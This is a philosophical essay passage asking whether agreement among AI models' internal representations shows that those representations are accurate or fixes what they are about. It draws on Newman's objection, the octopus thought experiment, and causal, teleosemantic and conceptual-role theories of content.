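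Models' internal states seem to be no more independent of one another than their answers are. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used probes to predict from models' activations whether a statement was true. The probes' errors were at least as correlated across models as the errors in the models' answers. Models still differ in many ways. When newer models from two providers scored the same texts in *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), their scores on one measure correlated at only 0.61.

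### Agreement about things that don't exist

The word "dragon" has the same neighbours in different languages, and Ramidi and Scharp expect pictures of dragons to have similar neighbours, such as pictures of serpents. They also give the examples of "Sherlock Holmes", a fictional person, and "round square", an impossible object. Models agree about dragons because storytellers and illustrators do. If agreement were the only evidence, it would support the existence of dragons no less than that of serpents.

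Models also agree about concepts that one of them has made up. In *Shared Imagination* (2024), Zhou, Xiong and colleagues had one model invent a concept (in physics, for example), write a four-option question about it, and mark one option as correct. A second model then had to answer the question without any other information. Across 13 models, the second model chose the marked answer 54 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The figure rose to 86 per cent when the first model wrote a paragraph about its concept before writing the question, even though the second model never received the paragraph.

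The questions contained some clues, such as the marked answer often being the longest when the question followed a paragraph. But always choosing the longest answer would not have been enough to match the models, and the researchers did much worse than the models when they tried 340 of the questions themselves. Older models, even large ones, also did poorly. The newer models seem to share detailed expectations about what a plausible textbook question looks like, which lead them to agree even when no fact determines the answer.

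Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, found 104 made-up software package names that five models from four companies all produced. Someone who counted the models as five independent witnesses would wrongly conclude that the packages exist.

Ramidi and Scharp say that Huh and colleagues' framework cannot even describe the shared structure in how models represent dragons. This seems too strong, since the framework can treat stories about dragons, like any other fiction, as a record of what people write.

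### When the common source is reliable

A defender of the platonic hypothesis can accept all this and reply that shared sources are often reliable. If ten students learn geography from the same accurate atlas, their agreement is no further evidence that the atlas is right, but what they learned is still accurate. People's descriptions of mountains, kitchens and dogs are mostly reliable, since people who were badly wrong about them would soon notice.

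This is a good reply to anyone who infers from shared sources that the shared structure is false. It also makes the case for accuracy depend on the reliability of human records, and much less on the number of models that agree. Researchers can check that reliability directly, for example by comparing the city coordinates they recover from a language model with a survey. Convergence still makes it less likely that a structure is an accident of one training run or one architecture, just as ten students' agreement suggests that none of them misread the atlas.

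The defender can also say that a structure may be accurate even though some items in it stand for nothing. A street plan with one invented street can be right about all the others. Ramidi and Scharp similarly hold that an item need not refer to anything as long as it belongs to a system of representations that people built up by interacting with the world. The place of "dragon" in the structure might even accurately reflect how people imagine dragons. But "dragon" could align across models as well as "crocodile" does, so a reader who didn't already know which of them exists could not find out from the alignment score.

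### Witnesses that could disagree

Fully independent witnesses are hard to find outside small artificial worlds where experimenters control every source. Even brains are only partly independent of models trained on text, because people wrote that text. Some instruments come closer, because their readings depend less on what people find worth recording.

Ramidi and Scharp describe a study in which Murugaboopathy and colleagues compared satellite images of neighbourhoods with descriptions that a language model generated from memory. After the researchers mapped both into a common space, the median cosine similarity was about 0.60, which is a generous measure because the mapping looks for the directions in which the two agree best. The two sources did contain different information, since images alone predicted local poverty with an *R*² of about 0.63 and adding the text raised this to 0.77.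 Ramidi and Scharp also describe a study in which Kumar and colleagues found that molecules with similar chemical features tend to get similar smell descriptions, such as "citrus" or "woody". A program given only the chemical features could predict the type of description with a score of 0.7 to 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Chemical structure doesn't depend on how people talk about smells, so this agreement links human descriptions to something outside them.

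Training on physical measurements doesn't guarantee independence, though. AI weather models learn from records of the atmosphere, yet *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports that different models' errors correlate at about 0.51 for forecasts one day ahead and 0.60 for seven days. Some weather is hard for any model to predict, which would produce shared errors even among independent models. Similar training objectives and gaps in the data could also produce them.

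Ramidi and Scharp also suggest comparing models trained on text from separate cultures. The most useful comparisons would be ones where human habits of thought are known to differ from the facts. A language model trained only on popular writing from before the eighteenth century would probably place whales near fish. A model trained on DNA should place them near hippopotamuses, their closest living relatives. A current language model might do the same, but its training text includes biologists' findings. The older text and the DNA can lead to different results, as they do for whales, so if both models placed wolves near dogs, that would be evidence about wolves and dogs.

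## Whether shared structure picks out one worldly property

Suppose a model trained on old books and a model trained on DNA both place wolves near dogs, and chance, model size and shared sources can't explain the agreement. Someone who already knows that the models' states stand for wolves and dogs can learn about those animals from the agreement. But that doesn't settle whether the agreement could make the states stand for wolves and dogs in the first place. One argument that it couldn't was first made about physics almost a century ago.

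### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that perception tells us only how the parts of the physical world are related. "It is only structure that we can validly infer", he wrote (quoted in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*). Max Newman objected in a 1928 review that this leaves almost nothing to know. His reason, quoted in *Structural Representation Claims, Newman's Objection and the Glub Lemma* (2013), was that "Any collection of things can be organised so as to have the structure", provided it contains the right number of things. *Is Structure Not Enough* explains that logic alone guarantees that a suitable relation exists, which leaves only the number of things for observation to discover.

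Suppose a network has four internal states, where state 1 is next to 2, 2 is next to 3, and 3 is next to 4, and the states are said to stand for Portugal, Spain, France and Germany in some order. There are 24 ways to assign the states to the countries. Even an absurd assignment, in which states 1 to 4 stand for France, Portugal, Germany and Spain, preserves the structure if some relation links France with Portugal, Portugal with Germany, and Germany with Spain, but no other pair. Such a relation exists, because in logic any set of pairs counts as a relation. The same reasoning applies to the other 23 assignments, and to any four objects in place of the countries.

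The trick fails once someone says which relation among the countries has to match.

| Relation that has to match | Assignments that work |
|---|---|
| Any relation at all | 24 |
| Sharing a land border | 2 |
| Distance between capitals | 1 |

Two assignments of states to countries preserve the borders, because the chain of countries can run in either direction. If distances between the states must also match those between the capitals, only one assignment works. Reversing the chain fails because Lisbon is about 500 kilometres from Madrid, while Berlin is about 880 kilometres from Paris.

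Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of the dispute. On the first, a claim about structure establishes only how many things there are. On the second, it describes how the relations among the things are arranged but not which things they are, which is far from trivial. The second reading fits neural networks better, because researchers can measure the structure of a network's states and find that most candidates for what the states are about don't share it. But this leaves open which of the remaining candidates the states are about. The Othello networks had this problem because renaming every square left the game's structure unchanged.

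### The same relation on both sides

Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen and his co-authors reply that researchers who compare models do specify the relation. In their study of language models and brain recordings, Li and colleagues compared nearest neighbours among the model's vectors with nearest neighbours among the brain's responses. They point out that they therefore claimed more than a match between some relation in the brain and some relation in the model. The relation is the same on both sides, a remedy they say Newman himself proposed.

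Shuffling the pairs lowers the alignment scores, which is a good answer to the charge that alignment is trivial. If any pairing worked equally well, the scores would not fall. But this answer works because both sides consist of vectors. Dogs and wolves are not vectors, so comparing a model with the animals themselves again raises Fodor and Lepore's question of which dimensions are the right ones.

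Specifying the relation also doesn't exclude the rivals that matter most here. How often writers mention "Portugal", "Spain", "France" and "Germany" together is a definite relation among those words. If writers mention neighbouring countries together most often, the network's four states match the words as well as they match the countries. The reply reduces an unlimited number of candidates to a short list that includes both the world and the text.

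Li and colleagues add a requirement, which they trace to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. They say structural similarity can ground content if the system uses the relations. That is plausible, but it means that structure alone does not fix the content.

### The octopus and the camera

In another argument, Søgaard's group uses alignment to answer a well-known thought experiment. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a very clever octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two castaways and learns the statistical patterns in their messages well enough to take over one side of the conversation. But the octopus has never come across a coconut, so it couldn't pick one out. Bender and Koller conclude that a system with access only to text cannot learn what words mean. In a second version, a language model also receives a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect them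 to the text, and has to answer questions such as how many dogs in a picture are jumping.

Li and colleagues argue that the second version fails if representations of pictures and words have similar structures, because a simple map would then connect the word "dog" with pictures of dogs. In their experiments, a map found using 297 known pairs did much better than chance on thousands of other concepts. Every method they tried without known pairs failed, although Schnaus and colleagues later matched small sets of classes without any. Ramidi and Scharp suggest giving the octopus a camera. It could try many maps between its pictures and the castaways' words until one fitted, and then produce an image of a coconut without ever having seen one.

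If that worked, the octopus could do what Bender and Koller thought impossible. But the map goes from word vectors to picture vectors, so it gives the words a reference only if the picture vectors already have one. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue more generally that linking one kind of representation to another doesn't explain how either came to be about anything.

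They illustrate it with an imaginary brain implant, the sensorigraph, which records everything a person sees, hears and does over a lifetime. A network learns from millions of these recordings to predict the next few seconds. Its state for "coconut" would have links to the look of a coconut, the sound of one cracking and the movements of opening one. But the network would still have only recordings, as a language model has only text. Even these links don't make the state pick out one worldly property, so agreement between separate vision and language models, which is a much weaker link, cannot do so either.

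Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that many systems of representations could be internally coherent, and something has to select the one that fits our world. They allow that words like "and" may be an exception, since their meaning may consist entirely in how they combine with other expressions. For "dog" or "Paris", they think structure can contribute to reference only together with causes and history. On their view, a state must carry information about the thing it represents, and learning or selection must have given it a function it can fail to perform.

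### Why agreement cannot separate truth from error

Landau and Keren apply Fodor's disjunction problem to convergence. They argue that alignment scores measure how activations vary with the inputs. But a state that responds to dogs may also become active when a horse appears in poor light. This is an error if the state represents dogs, but not if it represents *dog or horse in poor light*. The covariation is the same in both cases, so neither it nor a score computed from it can settle which content the state has.

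A theory of content has to distinguish correct representations from mistaken ones, and comparing two networks doesn't help with that. Suppose both networks place a photograph of a horse at dusk among pictures of dogs. They then share neighbours for that photograph, which raises their alignment score. If further training makes both place it among horses, they share neighbours again, and the score may be just as high.

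A defender of structure could answer that mistakes show up as local mismatches. A street plan of Lisbon with one street in the wrong place is still a plan of Lisbon, because everything else on it fits. Similarly, a network's states might be about animals because their overall arrangement fits animals best, and its state for the horse at dusk would then be misplaced. This allows for error only after someone has decided which domains may compete for the best fit. If one of them is how animals look in photographs, the state for the horse at dusk is exactly where it should be, and that domain fits better than the animals do.

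More data won't always help either. Ramidi and Scharp discuss "grue", a colour invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, for a different purpose. In their version, a thing is grue if it is green and someone observes it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every photograph of a green leaf in today's training data is also a photograph of a grue leaf. Any number of networks could therefore converge on the same state without giving any reason to prefer *green* to *grue*. Almost nobody would interpret a network as representing grue, but the reason must be something other than convergence, such as a general preference for natural properties. Shea's early account relied on such a preference, admitting only properties that can figure in natural laws.

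Landau and Keren's argument shows that alignment is not sufficient for determinate content. Measured alignment can still support a conclusion about content when combined with a theory of what content is, but how much it adds depends on the theory.

### If causes fix content

On a simple causal theory, a state is about whatever causes it. But causes come in chains. A dog reflects light, the light reaches a camera, the camera produces pixel values, and the pixel values activate the state. The dog, the light, the camera and the pixel values are all causes of the state, so each is a candidate for what the state is about.

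Agreement between a vision model and a language model seems to help narrow down what their states represent. The vision model's causal chain runs from the dog to pixels, while the language model's runs from the dog through someone's eyes to a sentence and then to tokens. If corresponding states have the same content, that content cannot be a pattern of pixels or a word, because neither appears in both chains. That leaves the dog, where both chains begin. Ramidi and Scharp describe a similar scene, in which two people look at the same dog and one photographs it while the other describes it. They think the shared object helps to anchor the meaning of both the picture and the words.

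Convergence matters in this argument because the difference between the two kinds of data eliminates candidates that either kind alone would leave in place. But both chains also pass through people who noticed the animal, classed it as a dog and thought it worth recording. *Thing that people class as a dog* therefore survives the elimination along with *dog*. Those two rarely differ in what they apply to, but *fish* and *thing that people class as a fish* did differ when people classed whales as fish.

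The argument also assumes that corresponding states have the same content, which is hard to justify for separate networks. On a causal theory, the content of a vision model's states depends on what causes them, and those causes are the same whether or not anyone has trained a language model. Agreement between two networks can therefore be evidence about which causes they have in common, but it can't fix the content of either. The assumption is more reasonable for a single system in which one state responds to both pictures and words, like the three brain regions that Ryskina and colleagues found.

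### If use fixes content

Functional theories explain what a state represents by what the state is for. In teleosemantic versions, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it gets that function from the history that shaped it. A frog's visual state could represent flies because earlier frogs with such states caught flies and survived. This makes error easy to define, because a state can fail to perform its function.

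On classical teleosemantics, two systems with identical structure can differ in content because their histories differ. Landau and Keren recall Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person that lightning produces by accident in a swamp. On this theory, Swampman's internal states have no content because they have no history. Similarly, if a random process assembled a network with exactly the same weights as a trained one, the two would get the maximum score on every alignment measure, but only the trained network's states could represent anything. On Shea's later theory, Swampman's states can acquire content once it begins to interact with its surroundings and learn from the results, so biological evolution isn't required.

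Shea also allows structure to help determine content, provided that the system exploits it. Hippocampal place cells in rats are the standard example. Each cell is most active in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together. According to several models of route planning, the rat's brain uses these links between cells to find a short path to a goal. If they are right, the links represent distances because the rat relies on the match between the links and the places to reach its goal.

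Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies this theory to language models that receive only text, and sets two conditions for a structural correspondence to ground content. First, the system's processing must be causally sensitive to the internal relation. The colours of neurons might happen to match some pattern outside the brain, but nothing in the brain responds to differences in their colour. Second, the system's success must depend on how well the internal structure matches what it represents. Distances among a frog's brain states might match distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy, but that match would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

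Some evidence suggests that language models meet the condition about sensitivity. Williams discusses a study by Merullo and colleagues, who found that certain layers add a particular vector when a model names a country's capital. They extracted the vector from a question about Poland and added it while the model processed other countries. It tended to move "China" towards "Beijing" and "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu", although it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. If the model really uses the offset between a country and its capital, then this relation among its states has effects, unlike the colours of neurons. That wouldn't show that distances in general have effects, and alignment scores measure distances.

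Neither of these conditions involves a second network. Convergence can still provide indirect evidence of use, by making it less likely that a structure is an accident of one training run. But some shared structure comes from the networks' design, as it does in untrained networks, and the networks may not use it. Networks can also use the same facts without being aligned, as Park's single-task networks did. On a functional theory, those networks could all count as representing the cities' positions, even though their similarity structures differed.

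### If conceptual role fixes content

Convergence is more directly relevant if meaning consists in relations among internal states. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) defend such a view, conceptual role theory, in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. They argue that reference can't determine the meaning of "postage stamp", because we can imagine stamps made of glass, stamps larger than a house, or stamps that ants make from scent, and nobody has considered all the possible cases in advance. These stamps share a role, in that someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. A model that connects stamps with paying, letters and delivery in the right ways has part of the meaning, even if it couldn't recognise a stamp.

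On this theory, two models that relate their states in the same ways share some meaning, even if nobody has first linked those states to the world. But alignment scores capture only a small part of a conceptual role. "Hot" and "cold" tend to have similar vectors because they occur in similar sentences, although they play opposite roles in reasoning. Knowing that "stamp" is near "letter" isn't enough to tell which of them someone attaches to the other. Tests of what a vector does inside a model are more informative. For example, Murphy and Brostow added a vector for "elephant" and changed a model's answers about legs and wheels.

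The theory also provides a different kind of content from the one at issue. A role is a position in a structure, so two systems with the same structure have the same roles, even if they deal with different things. Piantadosi and Hill say that having the right relations allows someone to determine a term's reference, but they also treat reference as an optional part of a role, important for some concepts and not for others. That is reasonable for "justice" or "perpetual motion machine". It is less helpful to a representationalist about experience, because the position of *red* among other colours does not settle which property an experience of a tomato attributes to the tomato.

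### Representing the world through the data

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to treat the world and the data as competing answers to what a network represents, as the argument so far has done. The example of hikers who write about mountains and trails together comes from Søgaard, and Ramidi and Scharp build a theory of meaning on it. They hold that a representation is about the things that were involved in the right way in producing it. If so, a network's representations can be about mountains *because* the network has learned the statistics of text about mountains.

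Many ordinary representations are about things their makers know only through other people's reports. A cartographer who has never left the office may draw a map entirely from surveyors' notebooks. The map gets its structure from the notebooks, but it is a map of the land. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of enriched uranium. Hardly anyone has been near any, yet people can think and talk about it because their words connect them to others who have. They regard a language model as a further link in such a chain of testimony.

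This refutes a common argument against worldly content, that a network which learned only from text can represent only text. The same argument would imply that most people cannot think about uranium, since they know of it only through what others have said or written. The view also explains why the months kept their order in word vectors even after researchers removed the direct evidence that months occur together. The seasons had left traces across the whole vocabulary. A theory limited to words can describe those traces, but it leaves out the Earth's orbit around the Sun, which is why they fit together.

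Ramidi and Scharp, who describe their theory as a sketch, don't say why "in the right way" applies to the mountain rather than to the hiker's experience or the text, which also helped produce the vector. The same process produced the vector for "dragon", which they accept refers to nothing. So being part of the process can't be enough to give a particular state worldly content.

How people use a map, rather than its structure, determines whether it represents the land or the surveyor's notebook. If the surveyor wrote down the wrong height for a hill, a map that repeats the figure is wrong even though it matches the notebook, because people use the map to walk across the land and correct it when the two disagree. If a historian used the map to record what the notebook contained, they would leave the figure as it is. The same drawing could serve either purpose, and the difference appears only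 where the notebook and the land disagree.

### When the text is wrong

Williams describes a case of this kind for language models. Suppose that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people hear about it at first and most keep writing that the capital is Warsaw. A language model that hasn't been retrained also outputs "Warsaw". This output is wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict what people are likely to write.

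A model's task depends partly on its training history. A language model first learns to predict the next token, and the learning algorithm corrects it by comparing its prediction with the actual text. The algorithm never corrects a likely continuation for being false. Williams concludes that a model with only this training has the task of producing probable text. Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and further training favours the kind they preferred. When people rank true answers above false ones, truth is among the causes of the model's later behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue on the same grounds that such a model can acquire the function of stating facts, so that it misrepresents the world when it gets them wrong. They think examples in a prompt can sometimes set a similar standard for a while, even without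 this further training.

But human feedback depends on what people believe. If the raters think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, training will favour "Sydney", just as it would if the text were wrong. It is still better to say that the raters are trying to reward truth and sometimes fail, as when a teacher marks a correct answer wrong, than to say that the model's task is to repeat what they believe. This account makes the model's content depend partly on other people's intentions. The objection is weaker when the correction doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, for example when a program runs code that the model has written and checks the result.

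The function of a whole model doesn't determine the function of each of its states. Williams points out that even a model whose only task is to predict text might rely on a map of the world. To continue a story told by someone who is bad at geography, the model might start from the true locations and then distort them, or it might rely only on which words tend to occur together. These two methods would give different results for Australia and Nigeria, since writers probably mention Sydney and Lagos with those countries more often than the capitals, Canberra and Abuja.

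Williams proposes testing which structure a model uses by changing its internal geometry in two ways. One change would bring the geometry closer to the facts, for instance by making the offset from "Australia" to "Canberra" more like the offset from "France" to "Paris". The other would bring it closer to the pattern of which words occur together. If the model relies on the facts, the first change should improve its performance more. For a model that only predicts text, performance has to be measured by the probability it gives to the actual text, not by the truth of its answers.

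No one seems to have run the full comparison. Chen and colleagues, in a study that Williams discusses, came close by changing two language models' activations for city names. Pushing a city's activation away from the one that fitted its true coordinates made the models considerably worse at naming its country, and pushing it closer helped slightly. This suggests that the geometry affects the models' answers. However, Chen and colleagues measured whether the answers were true, although both models had learned only to predict text, and they didn't make the corresponding change towards the word statistics.

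True locations can help a model predict text only because they affect what people write, in timetables, weather reports and travel stories as well as in lists of capitals. Even a clear experimental result could therefore show that a map of the world explains the model's success better than a table of which words occur together, but not that the map does better than *all* the regularities in text, which include the ones that make the map useful. The choice between saying that the model represents the world and saying that it represents its data then depends on which gives the better explanation. One arrangement of cities that accounts for success across all these kinds of text seems a better explanation than a long list of separate regularities.

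### A plush toy and a fly

These conditions can decide some of the cases that similarity structure leaves open. One such case is the plush toy dog whose photograph activates a vision model's state for dogs. If the people who labelled the training pictures called toy dogs "dog", training never penalised the model for treating toy and living dogs alike, and there is little reason to say that the state represents only living dogs. If training did penalise this, and the model's later answers about whether the pictured object needs feeding depend on the state, then *dog* is a better interpretation than *dog-like image*. Vision models with either history could have the same similarity structure.

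A system's history doesn't always settle what its task is. A frog snaps at small black flying things, and the habit survived because those things were usually flies. Williams, following Shea, concludes that the frog succeeds when it catches a fly and fails when it catches some other small black thing. But the flies helped the frog's ancestors because they were nutritious, and Williams allows that the frog's task may instead be to catch nutritious objects. If all the flies were nutritious and nothing else the frogs caught was, their history fits both descriptions. A network whose training never separated two properties would be in the same position, and so would every other network that learned from the same cases.
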